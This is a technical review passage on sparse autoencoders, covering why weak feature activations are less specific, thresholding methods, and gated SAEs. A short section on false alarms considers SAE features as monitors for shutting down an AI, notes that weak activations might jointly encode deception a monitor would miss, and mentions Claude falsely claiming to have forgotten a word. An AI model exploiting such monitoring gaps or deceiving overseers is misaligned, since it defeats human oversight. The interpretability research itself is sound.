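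A forum post, *Improving SAE’s by Sqrt()-ing L1 & Removing Lowest Activating Features*, compares four ways of removing weak activations from an SAE for the third layer of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. The methods removed the lowest few activations on each token, those below a percentage of the feature's maximum, those below a percentile of the feature's activations, or those below a single threshold for all features. The single threshold worked best. It halved L0 and raised the downstream loss by about 0.08 nats, which means the model gave the correct next token about 8% less probability on average.

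The reconstruction error rose in a similar way. The researchers take this as evidence against the idea that weak activations are noise, because noise should have affected only the reconstruction. They saw the same pattern in SAEs with other L0 values.

However, a weak activation can be useful to the model even when the feature's concept is absent from the text. Suppose the activation vector is $5v$, where $v$ is the direction of a concept that the SAE has no feature for. A feature for an unrelated concept has the direction $u$, and the dot product of $u$ and $v$ is 0.1. If this feature has an activation of 0.5, the squared error falls from 25 to 24.75, because the activation reconstructs a little of the missing concept, which the model may need. Removing it would make both the reconstruction and the predictions worse. The SAE in the experiment had only four times as many features as dimensions,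 so it probably lacked features for many concepts.

The single threshold also does not quite isolate activations that are small relative to their feature's maximum. Some features are about ten times as active as others on average, so a common threshold can remove even the strongest activations of a less active feature. The method based on a percentage of each feature's maximum avoids this, but it gave a worse trade-off between L0 and loss. This suggests that an activation's absolute size matters more to the model's predictions than its size relative to the feature's maximum.

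Removing weak activations can also remove entire features. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) describes SAEs that keep a fixed number of the strongest activations, either on each token or on average across a batch. The researchers trained these SAEs with 128 active features per token, then ran them with 64 or 32. They counted the features that activated on fewer than one token in 100,000. At 128, the ordinary SAEs had about as many of these rare features as an SAE trained to work at every budget up to 128. At 64 and 32, the ordinary SAEs had many more. Some of the harm from removing weak activations may therefore come from losing some features altogether, rather than from losing every feature's weakest activations.

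A commenter on the blog post about the bridge feature noted that removing weak activations does some harm, though less than removing strong ones. We would expect less harm simply because weak activations are smaller, so a fairer comparison would remove equal total amounts of weak and strong activation. Another useful control would replace each weak activation with the feature's average weak activation. If the loss then returned to normal, a constant contribution from the feature would be enough, and the differences between its weak activations would not matter.

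When Bricken and colleagues removed their Arabic feature, the model's predictions changed more where the feature was more active. The only tokens that became more likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts. But even in their weaker examples, the feature was about half as active as in the others, well above barely active. They also set the feature to zero across the whole passage, so the effect where it was weakly active may partly come from stronger activations earlier. A cleaner test would remove only the weak activations.

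Their plot of activations weighted by size partly substitutes for such a test. It shows that mistaken weak activations can account for only a small part of the Arabic feature's total effect on the output scores, but it doesn't show whether that part helps or harms the predictions.

Quirke and colleagues tested whether a model depends less on features that people cannot interpret. They sorted features into groups by interpretability score, with roughly the same number of firings in each group, and removed one group at a time. Nearly all the groups had about the same effect on the loss, except for two with very high scores, which mattered more. So being hard to interpret is poor evidence that an activation is irrelevant to the model. But the test removed whole features, and the result could differ for weak and strong activations of the same feature.

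### Ambiguous and graded text

Testing whether activation strength represents confidence requires text with a known degree of ambiguity. Suppose a feature represents legal contracts. A passage that begins "This agreement" might be a contract or a news report about a treaty, and counting such passages in the training data gives the share that are contracts. Suppose that share is 30%, but 95% when the next words are "is made between". If activation strength represents confidence, the feature should activate more strongly after the longer opening. It should also activate about equally after any two openings that make a contract equally likely, even if their wording is very different.

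To test whether weak activation reflects similarity to a feature's concept, one could run a feature for contracts on texts whose subjects are obvious, such as wills, statutes and formal letters. People who haven't seen the activations would rate how similar each text is to a contract, and the test would be whether activation rises with their ratings.

If interference causes the weak activations, they should instead depend on text unrelated to contracts. One could test this by inserting a recipe or some computer code before the same opening, without changing how likely a contract is. The weak activations should then rise or fall depending on the insertion, and should change most for concepts whose directions overlap most with the feature's.

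Another test can show whether a weak activation represents a probability or only a piece of evidence, by comparing documents with different amounts of Arabic. When the Arabic feature is barely active, it multiplies the odds of Arabic by about 250, which gives a 25% chance in the data as a whole. If a weak activation always multiplies the odds by 250, it will be correct about 97% of the time in documents where Arabic makes up 10% of tokens, and about 2% of the time in documents where it makes up 0.01%. If it represents a probability that already takes the rest of the document into account, it should be correct about 25% of the time in both.

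Measuring how the loss changes when weak activations are removed can help tell the explanations apart, but it is not enough by itself. Suppose a weak activation raises the model's estimate that the next token is Arabic from 0.1% to 25%. If the next token is Arabic in 25% of these cases, removing the activation raises the loss by 1.17 nats on average, counting only whether the token is Arabic. If it is Arabic in just 0.1% of them, removing the activation lowers the loss by 0.28 nats. The break-even point is about 5%, so a feature could overstate the probability almost fivefold and still improve the model's predictions.

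*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) gives evidence that intermediate values can be meaningful, at least in models built to be easy to interpret. It studies models in which most weights are zero. To test whether the sizes of internal values mattered, the researchers forced each value to be either on or off and measured how well the model still did its task. Some values did not seem to work when reduced to on or off, but they were still understandable. One took three distinct levels, for text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a list within a list. Others grew steadily through the text, which helped the model pay more attention to recent tokens.

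The middle level of the bracket-counting unit correctly represents a single list, but a reader who took it for a weak activation of "doubly nested list" would call it a mistake. However, these units are part of the model, not features learned by an SAE, and they represent depth and position rather than confidence.

Binary SAEs, whose features are either on or off, provide evidence against the idea that activation strength represents confidence. Quirke and colleagues trained these SAEs as well as binary transcoders, and tested whether a simple classifier could recognise concepts from a few of the transcoders' features. If strength represented confidence, removing it should make this harder. After fine-tuning, however, the binary transcoders scored higher than ordinary ones in three of the four layers tested, with the largest difference being 67.8 against 60.4. In the earliest layer they scored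 lower, at 64.0 against 69.1.

This does not show that activation strengths in the ordinary transcoders were meaningless. The binary ones learned different features, and they could represent a graded quantity by switching on more features as it increased. Both kinds also kept only the strongest activations on each token, which removed many of the weak ones.

*Tokenized SAEs* (2025) gives a more direct argument that weak activations detect nothing. Larger activations tend to go with a higher cosine similarity between the activation vector and the feature's encoder weights, so when an activation is small, the feature's signal is probably absent. But the low similarity is largely a restatement of the small activation. If the bias is zero and the encoder weights have length one, the activation equals the cosine similarity times the length of the activation vector. The similarity can also be low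 when the feature's concept is present, if many other concepts are present too. With 40 concepts at strength 5 in perpendicular directions, the vector has a length of about 32, and its similarity to each concept's direction is only about 0.16.

### Other dictionaries and other encoders

If the SAE causes the mistaken weak activations, they should change when the SAE does. The simplest test is to train two SAEs on the same model from different random starting points and give both the same activation vectors. If a feature is weakly active on a token and its counterpart in the other SAE is off, the difference must come from the SAEs. If both are weakly active on the same wrong tokens, the cause may be in the model's activations or in a limitation the SAEs share, such as a linear encoder. Bricken and colleagues' comparison of two Arabic features can't show whether the SAE is the cause, because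 the features came from two different language models.

The effect of dictionary size is also difficult to test fairly. Bricken and colleagues published a series of SAEs for one model that increase in size while the L1 coefficient stays fixed, which keeps several other causes constant. But larger SAEs tend to divide a topic among narrower features, and one SAE in the series has more than a hundred features that mainly respond to the word "the" in different contexts. If the feature for "the" in mathematics activates weakly on "the" in a novel, that is an error, but the same activation would be correct for a general "the" feature in a smaller SAE. Specificity at weak activations could therefore fall as dictionaries grow, even if the larger ones represent the model better.

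A wider SAE doesn't necessarily have features that fire more reliably, either. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) evaluated 141 SAEs of several kinds. Some features did not reliably fire on their own published examples, probably because the examples had been shortened, and the researchers excluded features that fired on fewer than 90% of their examples. They excluded a larger share of features from wider SAEs, perhaps because those features depend on more of the surrounding text. This result concerns missing activations rather than wrong ones.

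Another test keeps the dictionary and replaces only the encoder. Lewis Smith did this in *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, a report by researchers at Google DeepMind. He used gradient pursuit, which repeatedly picks the feature that best matches the part of the vector not yet explained, then adjusts the activations of all the features picked so far. With the same dictionary and the same L0, gradient pursuit generally degraded the model's predictions much less than the SAE's own encoder did.

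Smith plotted the activations from both methods for one feature of an SAE with an L0 of about 40. The two methods agreed closely when the feature was strongly active, but their weak activations were barely correlated. We would expect this if many weak activations are artifacts of the encoder. If weak activations accurately reflected confidence or closeness, two good methods should agree on them more closely.

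But the two methods differ in other ways that could lower the correlation. Gradient pursuit selects only about 40 features per vector, so it may leave out a concept that is present but weak. It usually gives the features it selects fairly large activations, whereas the SAE's encoder produces many activations close to zero. Smith thought the limitations of a linear encoder probably explained those small values, but he was unsure whether weak activations are mostly noise or the two methods detect weak concepts differently. He looked at a few features by hand and saw no obvious difference in how interpretable they were under the two methods.

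One test is to take the tokens on which the encoder and the search disagree and check whether the concept is present. If the search is right more often, the problem is in the encoder. If neither is right, the problem is in the dictionary or the model. The test should cover several dictionaries, because a search that uses the wrong directions may fit the vector in a different wrong way.

Smith found another sign that dictionaries differ in quality. In a one-layer model, he compared dictionaries from SAEs trained with different L1 penalties, using gradient pursuit to find the activations. The dictionary from an SAE with an L0 of 99 gave the best predictions, even when gradient pursuit used far fewer features per vector. For example, it did better at an L0 of 20 than a dictionary trained for that level. He got similar results in larger models, and when he kept the original encoder and set all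 but the strongest activations to zero.

This fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's argument that training with too few active features distorts the learned features. It also means that an SAE with many weak activations can learn better directions than one with few. But Smith measured the model's predictions rather than specificity, so the better dictionary may still have features that activate weakly on the wrong text.

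### Artificial data with known concepts

In SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark of artificial data, each vector is a sum of known directions. The researchers choose which concepts are present, so ambiguous text and overly narrow feature names can't explain a loss of specificity. If features still become less specific as they activate more weakly, an imperfect dictionary and interference are enough to produce the decline.

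Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched each feature to the concept with the most similar direction and calculated an F1 score, which combines specificity and sensitivity into a number between 0 and 1. The best scores, about 0.88, came from Matryoshka SAEs, in which increasingly large groups of features must each reconstruct the vector without the rest. Training an SAE with a higher L0 made its features more sensitive but less specific, as one would expect if many of the additional activations were on the wrong concept.

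They also trained linear probes on examples labelled with the correct answer. The probes had an average F1 score of 0.974 and a specificity of 98%, so linear probes can detect most of the tested concepts very well from these vectors despite the interference. This suggests that at least some of the SAEs' errors come from how the SAEs learn rather than from interference in the vectors. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso similarly conclude that the bottleneck lies in the SAEs and their training.

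The comparison was slightly uneven, though. The researchers chose the best threshold for each probe on separate data, but they counted an SAE feature as active whenever its activation was above zero, so an activation of 0.01 counted as much as one of 5. Some of the difference between 0.88 and 0.974 may come from weak activations that a threshold would have removed. The probes also covered only the 4,096 most common concepts, and the previous section's calculation suggests that rarer ones would be harder to detect.

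These scores average over strong and weak activations. To measure how specificity declines as activations weaken, one would group each feature's activations by strength and calculate the specificity of each group. One could then repeat this with the true directions in place of the learned ones. Errors that disappeared would be due to the dictionary, and the rest would be due to the encoder or to the overlap between directions.

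Most concepts in the benchmark are present at a strength of around 4 or 5, with little variation. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strengths vary much more, the F1 score fell for every type of SAE. They explain that a concept at low strength is hard to distinguish from the noise of overlapping directions, as the interference view predicts.

Some of that fall may come from how the benchmark defines its data. At the widest setting, the strengths have a standard deviation of 10, so about a third of the values drawn for a typical concept would be negative. The benchmark sets these to zero but still counts the concept as present, even though it adds nothing to the vector and no method could detect it.

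Changing other properties of the data gives some support to the view that the dictionary causes the problem. Strengthening the correlations between concepts increased the variance that the SAEs explained, but slightly lowered their F1 scores. This would be expected if SAEs improve their reconstruction by mixing concepts that occur together.

How well an SAE does on this benchmark also depends on details of its training. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four types and found that the average similarity between their features' directions and the true ones ranged from 0.31 to 0.83. The Matryoshka type came last, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had ranked it first for both F1 score and a related measure of similarity. The data have 34 active concepts on average, but all four types did better with 100 active features than with 20. These differences are large enough that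 a decline in one SAE would be weak evidence about SAEs in general.

The artificial data contain neither confidence nor closeness, so they cannot show how much either matters in a real model. The SAEs also had far fewer features than the data had concepts, which made some mixing of concepts almost unavoidable. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this deliberately, since SAEs for language models probably have too few features as well.

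### What each explanation predicts

In the table, "the decline" means the fall in specificity at weak activations. Each entry gives what one would expect if a single explanation accounted for the whole decline.

| Explanation | Removing weak activations | Ambiguous or graded text | A better dictionary or encoder | Artificial data with known concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength represents confidence | Predictions get worse | Activation follows the probability of the concept given the text so far | The decline remains | No decline, because nothing is ambiguous |
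| Strength represents closeness | Predictions get worse, mainly on related text | Activation follows ratings of similarity, even on clear text | The decline remains | No decline unless related concepts have similar directions |
| The name is too narrow | Predictions get worse | Activation follows a better description of the feature | The decline remains until someone changes the name | No decline, because the concepts are known |
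| The dictionary is imperfect | Predictions may get worse, because weak activations can stand in for missing features | Activation depends on which other concepts the feature has mixed in | The decline shrinks, and the errors differ between training runs | The decline appears, but shrinks with the true directions |
| The model's features interfere | Little change, or an improvement, if the errors arise in the SAE's encoder; some change if the model itself misfires | Activation shifts with unrelated concepts in the text | A better encoder removes errors from overlap, but the model's own misfires remain | The decline appears even with the true directions if the encoder is linear, and grows as they become more crowded |

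## Setting weak activations to zero after training

People who use an SAE can discard its weak activations without knowing why those activations are unspecific. Templeton and colleagues observed that rounding activations below a threshold to zero can improve specificity at the low end without substantially increasing the reconstruction error. They give this as one reason they were not too concerned about low specificity there.

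They give no figures for the threshold, the improvement in specificity or the rise in error. They also cite two works whose techniques might address the same problem. One introduced gated SAEs, which decide separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. The other is *Improving SAE’s by Sqrt()-ing L1 & Removing Lowest Activating Features*, the forum post in which a single threshold halved L0 for Pythia-70M. That post found that the reconstruction error rose, but it did not measure specificity.

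If weak activations are less specific than strong ones, removing them must raise a feature's overall specificity. For the invented feature with 1,000 firings, 700 of them below 1, a threshold of 1 raises specificity from about 50% to 95%. But the activations above the threshold don't change, so each is as trustworthy as before.

### Hard and soft thresholding

Rounding small activations to zero is called hard thresholding. Soft thresholding subtracts the threshold from every activation and replaces negative results with zero. For an activation $f$ and a threshold $\theta$, the two rules are

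$$H_\theta(f) = \begin{cases} f & \text{if } f > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad S_\theta(f) = \max(f - \theta,\, 0).$$

Hard thresholding sets activations below a threshold to zero, and soft thresholding also subtracts the threshold from the activations that remain. With a threshold of 1, hard thresholding turns activations of 0.4 and 6 into 0 and 6, while soft thresholding turns them into 0 and 5.

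Lowering a feature's encoder bias by 1 is a form of soft thresholding, because it subtracts 1 from every pre-activation before the ReLU. The forum post treated this as equivalent to removing weak activations, until a commenter corrected it.

An L1 penalty has a similar effect during training. Suppose a concept is present at strength $g$ and its direction is perpendicular to all the others. The activation $f$ that minimises $(g - f)^2 + \lambda f$ is $g - \lambda/2$, or zero if $g$ is below $\lambda/2$. Wright and Sharkey (2024) derive the same pattern in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*. The penalty lowers each activation by a constant amount, or to zero if it would have been smaller than that amount. An SAE trained with an L1 penalty has therefore soft-thresholded its activations before anyone applies a hard threshold.

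Soft thresholding avoids sudden jumps. With a threshold of 1, hard thresholding turns 0.99 into 0 but leaves 1.01 unchanged, so a tiny change in the input can switch a feature from off to clearly on.

### The cost in reconstruction

A threshold can reduce L0 a great deal while adding little reconstruction error, because L0 counts all active features equally, while the error depends on the squares of their activations. Suppose a token activates 23 features with mutually perpendicular directions of length one. Three have activations of 10, 8 and 5, and the other twenty have activations of 0.3. A threshold of 1 removes the twenty weak features, which are 87% of the active features. Because the directions are perpendicular, the squared length of the reconstruction is the sum of the squared activations, which is 190.8. The weak features contribute only 1.8 of this, or 0.9%.

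If these activations are the true strengths of the concepts, soft thresholding gives a larger error, because it adds 1 for each of the three strong activations and brings the total to 4.8. An L1 penalty with $\lambda = 2$ would do the same. This may explain why *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found that training with a low L1 penalty and then applying a hard threshold is sometimes more efficient than training with a higher penalty that gives a similar L0. The low penalty shrinks the strong activations less, and the threshold removes the weak ones.

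For an SAE trained with an L1 penalty, the squares alone underestimate the cost. Let $r = x - \hat{x}$ be the part of the activation vector that the SAE leaves unexplained, and suppose that the activations minimise the training loss for this token. A small increase in the activation of feature $i$ changes the loss at a rate of $-2\,d_i \cdot r + \lambda$. At the minimum this rate is zero for every active feature, so $d_i \cdot r = \lambda/2$. Setting an activation $f$ to zero adds $f d_i$ to the unexplained part, and the new error is

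$$\lVert r + f d_i \rVert^2 = \lVert r \rVert^2 + 2f\,(d_i \cdot r) + f^2 = \lVert r \rVert^2 + \lambda f + f^2 .$$

Removing the activation therefore adds $f^2 + \lambda f$ to the reconstruction error. The term $\lambda f$ appears because the penalty makes the activation smaller than the feature's actual contribution to the vector. With $\lambda = 1$, removing an activation of 0.3 adds 0.39, compared with 0.09 from $f^2$ alone.

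In the example with 23 features, if the penalty has lowered every activation by 0.5, the true strengths are 10.5, 8.5, 5.5 and 0.8 for each of the twenty weak features, with a total squared size of about 226. Removing the twenty weak activations then adds 7.8 to the squared error, or 3.5% of that total. But the error was only 5.75 before, so it more than doubles. An increase can be small compared with the activation vector and still be large compared with the existing error. For an SAE that already leaves 35% of the variance unexplained, adding 3.5 percentage points would raise the error by only a tenth.

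Templeton and colleagues used an L1 coefficient $\lambda$ of 5, after scaling the model's activations to a standard size. If their SAEs' activations were close to optimal, $\lambda f$ was the larger part of the reconstruction error added by setting any feature activation below 5 to zero.

The formula for a single activation holds even if the directions are not perpendicular. Correlated directions matter when a threshold removes several activations at once, because the total cost is then

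$$\sum_{i \in S} \left( f_i^2 + \lambda f_i \right) + \sum_{\substack{i,j \in S \\ i \neq j}} f_i f_j\,(d_i \cdot d_j),$$

where $S$ is the set of removed activations. If the dot products are positive as often as negative, the second sum mostly cancels. If they are mostly positive, it can be much larger than the first. Suppose the twenty weak features all have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with one another. Together, their activations of 0.3 make a vector of length 4.3, almost as long as the contribution of the feature with an activation of 5. A threshold that considers each activation separately would remove all of it. This could happen if the SAE has no feature for a concept and represents it with many related features instead.

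Real encoders also don't find the optimal activations. If the best activation for a token is $f^*$, with the other features held fixed, removing an activation $f$ changes the error by $f(2f^* - f)$. Removal therefore reduces the error when $f$ is more than twice $f^*$. For example, removing an activation of 0.3 that should have been 0.1 reduces the error by 0.03. A threshold can therefore improve the reconstruction on some tokens.

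On average, though, weak activations seem to improve reconstruction. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* tested how well trained SAEs reconstruct vectors from only the strongest activations on each token. For SAEs with a ReLU, the reconstruction kept improving until it included every positive activation. The researchers also searched for better activation values while keeping the same features active. This reduced both the reconstruction error and the downstream loss, and it tended to raise the activations of SAEs trained with an L1 penalty. Adjusting the remaining activations in this way after thresholding could recover some of the lost reconstruction quality, because increasing them could compensate for part of what the threshold removed.

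### Choosing a threshold

The simplest choice is a single threshold for all features, which gave the best trade-off between L0 and downstream loss in the forum post. The cost formula suggests why. If interactions between directions are small, removing an activation costs more the larger it is, no matter which feature or token it belongs to. The cheapest way to remove a given number of activations is therefore to remove the smallest ones in the whole dataset. (If the directions have different lengths, each activation must first be multiplied by the length of its direction.)

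However, this comparison does not show that a single threshold is best for specificity. If one feature has a maximum activation of 20 and another has a maximum of 0.8, a threshold of 1 removes all of the second's activations, even if they are correct. The post doesn't report which threshold halved L0, but on the few inputs examined, the median activation was 0.28, and a threshold at the median removes half of the activations.

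Some SAEs need a single threshold because they keep only the strongest activations in each batch during training, so whether a feature is active on one text can depend on which other texts are in the batch. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) replaced this rule after training with a fixed threshold, the smallest activation that the rule kept, averaged over batches of new data. For one SAE, the threshold was between 0.783 and 0.787 in three training runs, and for another it was between 0.741 and 0.743. This method is stable and needs no labels, but it is designed to reproduce the sparsity of training, not to reach a particular level of specificity.

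Setting each feature's threshold at a share of its maximum activation, such as 10%, treats the features with maximums of 20 and 0.8 more evenly, giving them thresholds of 2 and 0.08. But the maximum depends on a single token and can only grow as one looks at more text. The method also assumes that every feature becomes unreliable at the same fraction of its maximum. Bricken and colleagues' DNA and Arabic features suggest otherwise, since nearly all of the DNA feature's apparent errors at low activations were errors in the test.

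With labelled text, one can choose each feature's threshold to reach a target specificity. For a target of 95%, one would take the lowest threshold at which 95% of the remaining activations are on text with the concept. This is the only one of these methods based on specificity itself, but it requires many labels. Templeton and colleagues had a language model rate about 1,000 activations for each of four features. Doing the same for every feature in their smallest SAE would take about a billion ratings.

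The result also holds only for text in which the concept is about as common as in the labelled data. If 99% of a feature's firings are correct in a test set where half the programs have errors, only about 9% would be correct in text where one program in a thousand has an error.

Another approach is to estimate how large the readings are when a concept is absent and set the threshold above that level. Okonkwo, Castellanos and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Ranks Does a Token Need?*, did this for LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adds a small number of simple components to a model's weight matrices. Each component responds to one direction of the activation vector. On a given token, a few responses were large, and the rest formed a bell curve about as wide as the one from an untrained adapter. They estimate its standard deviation as

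$$\hat{\sigma} = \frac{\operatorname{median}_i |u_i|}{0.674},$$

where $u_i$ is the token's response to component $i$. The median works well here because a few very large responses hardly affect it. When they set the responses below the noise level to zero after training, the model kept its accuracy on the tasks it had been trained for and improved on a general knowledge test. Keeping the same number of components at random, or a fixed number of the strongest on each token, reduced its accuracy.

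To apply this to an SAE, one would have to take the median of the encoder's weighted sums before the bias and the ReLU, because most SAE activations are exactly zero and so their median is zero too. An SAE also has far more features than the 32 components in a typical adapter studied by Okonkwo and colleagues, so there are more chances for noise to produce a large reading. A classical rule that they use as an upper limit sets the threshold at $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ for $n$ readings, which is about 4.4 standard deviations for 16,384 features.

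In the earlier example of interference, the standard deviation was 0.78 and the concept appeared at strength 5 on 1,000 of a million tokens. The rule gives a threshold of about 3.4. The feature would then be wrongly active on about 5 tokens and miss about 23 of the 1,000 that contain the concept. But if the concept's strength were spread evenly between 0 and 5, the feature would miss about 69% of those 1,000 tokens. We can use a noise estimate to work out how high the threshold must be to exclude interference, but not how many real examples are below it.

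Okonkwo and colleagues usually choose a lower threshold by estimating the error it would cause. For responses divided by $\hat{\sigma}$, written $v_i$, and a soft threshold $c$, the estimate is

$$n - 2N_c + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \min(v_i^2,\, c^2),$$

where $N_c$ is the number of responses no larger than $c$ in size. A higher threshold removes more noise, which raises $N_c$, but it also lowers the large responses more, which raises the last sum. If the noise really is normally distributed, this estimates the squared distance from the true values without any labels. It aims for accurate values rather than a particular specificity, so the best threshold by this measure can still let many false activations of a rare concept through.

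A threshold applied to each feature separately cannot account for overlap between features. Suppose two components write the same direction and both respond at 3. With a soft threshold of 1, each contributes 2, for a total of 4, although 2 would be enough. Okonkwo and colleagues add a step that compares the active components and corrects for this double counting. In an SAE, such a step could remove a feature that is active only because it resembles a stronger one, even if its activation is above the threshold.

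### False alarms and misses

The main objection to thresholds is that a feature used as an alarm would miss some real cases. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* considers shutting down an AI when its "code error" feature fires too often. It argues that this would cause too many false alarms, because the feature also fires on many things other than code errors. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss some real errors.

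Templeton and colleagues found that the feature responds to a wide range of errors in code, including a misspelled variable in Python, C and Scheme, division by zero and invalid input to a function, but not to spelling mistakes in English prose. They rated specificity at different activation strengths for four other features, not this one, so the claim about its false alarms is extrapolated from features like the Golden Gate Bridge one. This is plausible, but nobody has shown how many of the feature's weak activations are wrong.

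For the invented feature with 1,000 firings, a threshold of 1 reduces false alarms from 505 to 15 but also removes 210 of the 495 correct alarms. Even with no threshold, the alarm would miss errors that activate only other features, and Templeton and colleagues suspect that many features represent different kinds of code error.

A threshold probably removes correct activations more often in some contexts than in others. In artificial data, *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* found that absorption is sometimes partial, meaning the general feature still fires, but weakly. Setting these correct activations to zero turns them into misses. In artificial data with ten concepts, *Beyond a Bag of Features* found that combining concepts rarely activated unexpected features, but it switched off some that were active for the concepts separately, perhaps because their activations fell below the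 ReLU's cut-off at zero. A higher cut-off would presumably switch off more. An alarm with a high threshold may therefore work well on simple test cases but fail on text that combines several concepts.

Thresholding also hides weak activations without explaining them. Whatever caused them is still in the model's activation vector, but the threshold moves it from the autoencoder's reconstruction to the reconstruction error, the part of the vector that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. When Templeton and colleagues changed features to influence the model, they added this error back unchanged. In such an experiment, whatever the threshold removed from the reconstruction would still reach the model's later layers.

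This could matter for safety. A commenter on the blog post suggested that weak activations of several other features might together represent deception or a code error, in which case someone who looked only at strong activations would miss it. The commenter also mentioned some evidence against this for code errors. When Templeton and colleagues set the code error feature to minus five times its maximum, the model predicted the output that a faulty program would have produced without the bug. The feature's direction therefore affects how the model handles errors, but the effect of such an extreme value is little evidence about weak activations, of this feature or of others.

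If a detector's readings with and without the concept overlap, it has to trade false alarms for misses. The right threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, it is worth raising an alarm whenever the probability of the concept is above 1%. The Arabic feature's weakest activations, with a specificity of 25%, would easily qualify. A low threshold could then select text for a more careful check, rather than shut anything down. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the probability should be above 50%, and most weak activations of a feature for a rare concept would not qualify.

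A high threshold may be better for someone who only wants to read which concepts a model is representing. Another commenter on the blog post proposes hiding activations below about 50% of a feature's maximum, so that a reader sees only the strongly active features. This display's usefulness depends on how many tokens have any feature above that level. The post includes a request for Anthropic to measure this for every percentage of the maximum. If most tokens had none, the display would be easy to read but would show nothing for most of the text.

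Classification experiments suggest that a better threshold alone will not make SAE features good detectors. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each task, they selected the SAE features whose average activations differed most between the two answers and trained a simple classifier on them. They compared this classifier with others trained without an SAE, including logistic regression on the model's own activations.

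They measured performance by the probability that a classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. This measure does not depend on the classifier's cut-off, so a better cut-off could not have improved the results. They used separate validation data to choose the best method for each task. The SAE classifier was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including it as an option slightly lowered the average test performance. It also brought no meaningful improvement when examples were scarce, one answer was much rarer than the other, or some labels were wrong. The SAE classifier often did worse than logistic regression on text that differed from the training examples, such as text in another language.

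At a given dictionary size, SAEs with a higher L0 produced better classifiers, and classifiers that used more features also did better. The additional active features may therefore carry useful information that a strict threshold would discard. But the SAEs with different L0 values were trained separately, so those with a higher L0 may have learned better directions, as Smith found with gradient pursuit. The SAEs in the main experiments also already had thresholds, so the results don't show what the weakest activations contribute.

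If labelled data is available to set the threshold at which a feature triggers an alarm, the same labels could train a classifier directly on the model's activations, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that such classifiers usually work at least as well. SAE features have a clearer advantage when nobody knows in advance what to look for. For example, Templeton and colleagues noticed that a feature for internal conflict was active just before Claude falsely claimed to have forgotten a word, and they say they might not have thought to look for it. But there are no labelled examples of a concept that nobody had thought of, so labels can't be used to set its feature's threshold.

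## Autoencoders trained with a threshold

If researchers apply a threshold only after training, the SAE keeps the biases and directions it learned when weak activations were not set to zero. In 2024, several groups instead built the threshold into the encoder so that the rest of the SAE could adapt to it during training. They mainly wanted to improve reconstruction, and there is less evidence on whether the remaining weak activations also become easier to interpret.

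### What a ReLU gets wrong

Lowering a feature's bias removes weak false activations, but it also lowers the true ones. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) gives this dilemma as the reason for replacing the ReLU. If removing the false activations takes a bias of −2, true activations of 4, 6 and 10 become 2, 4 and 8. A threshold of 2 would remove the same false activations and leave the true ones unchanged.

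Rescaling the activations afterwards does not restore them all, because the bias subtracts a constant and no single factor can reverse that at every strength. If the bias subtracts 2, activations of 4, 6 and 10 become 2, 4 and 8. Multiplying these by 1.5 restores the 6, but the 4 comes back as 3 and the 10 as 12.

An L1 penalty also subtracts a constant from each activation, which makes the SAE's reconstructions too short. In SAEs trained with this penalty on the six layers of Pythia-70M, the reconstructions for the first five layers were on average 84% to 89% as long as the original activation vectors. Fine-tuning one scaling factor per feature, without the penalty, removed about 16% of the rise in perplexity (the exponential of the loss) that the SAEs caused. Fine-tuning the features' directions as well removed about 24%.

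Most of the harm therefore remained, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports a similar result. Keeping the same features active and searching for their best strengths closed only part of the gap between ReLU SAEs and SAEs that keep a fixed number of features. The rest of the gap must come from which features the ReLU SAE activates or from the directions it has learned.

### Gated SAEs

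Autoencoders with a hard threshold predate SAEs for language models. Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that Konda, Memisevic and Krueger used one in the mid-2010s, under the name TRec. The encoder computes each unit's weighted sum and passes it to the decoder unchanged if it exceeds the threshold. Otherwise, it passes zero.

Gated SAEs reach a similar result by a longer route. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that a ReLU encoder has two jobs, detecting which features are present and estimating how strong they are. The L1 penalty helps with detection but biases the estimates. They therefore gave each feature two paths with the same weights but different biases:

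$$f_i(x) = \mathbf{1}\big[s_i + g_i > 0\big]\cdot \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e^{r_i} s_i + m_i\big), \qquad s_i = w_i \cdot (x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}).$$

The term in square brackets is the gate. It equals 1 if the weighted sum $s_i$ plus the gate bias $g_i$ is positive, and 0 otherwise. The other path computes the strength from $s_i$, using a scaling factor $e^{r_i}$ and its own bias $m_i$. If $g_i = -2$ and both $r_i$ and $m_i$ are zero, a weighted sum of 1.5 gives an activation of 0, and a weighted sum of 6 gives an activation of 6. The gate acts as a threshold on the strength, which is 2 in this example and $m_i - e^{r_i} g_i$ in general.

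Training the gate takes some care, because a step from 0 to 1 has no useful slope for gradient descent to follow. The loss therefore has three parts:

- the reconstruction error of the SAE's actual output;
- an L1 penalty on the positive gate values $s_i + g_i$, rather than on the activations;
- the error of an extra reconstruction that uses the positive gate values as if they were activations.

Without the extra reconstruction, the penalty would push the gate values down and nothing would push them up when a feature is useful. The gate values still shrink, but this reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so the shrinkage cannot distort the learned directions through it. Running the decoder twice raises the computation for each training step by half.

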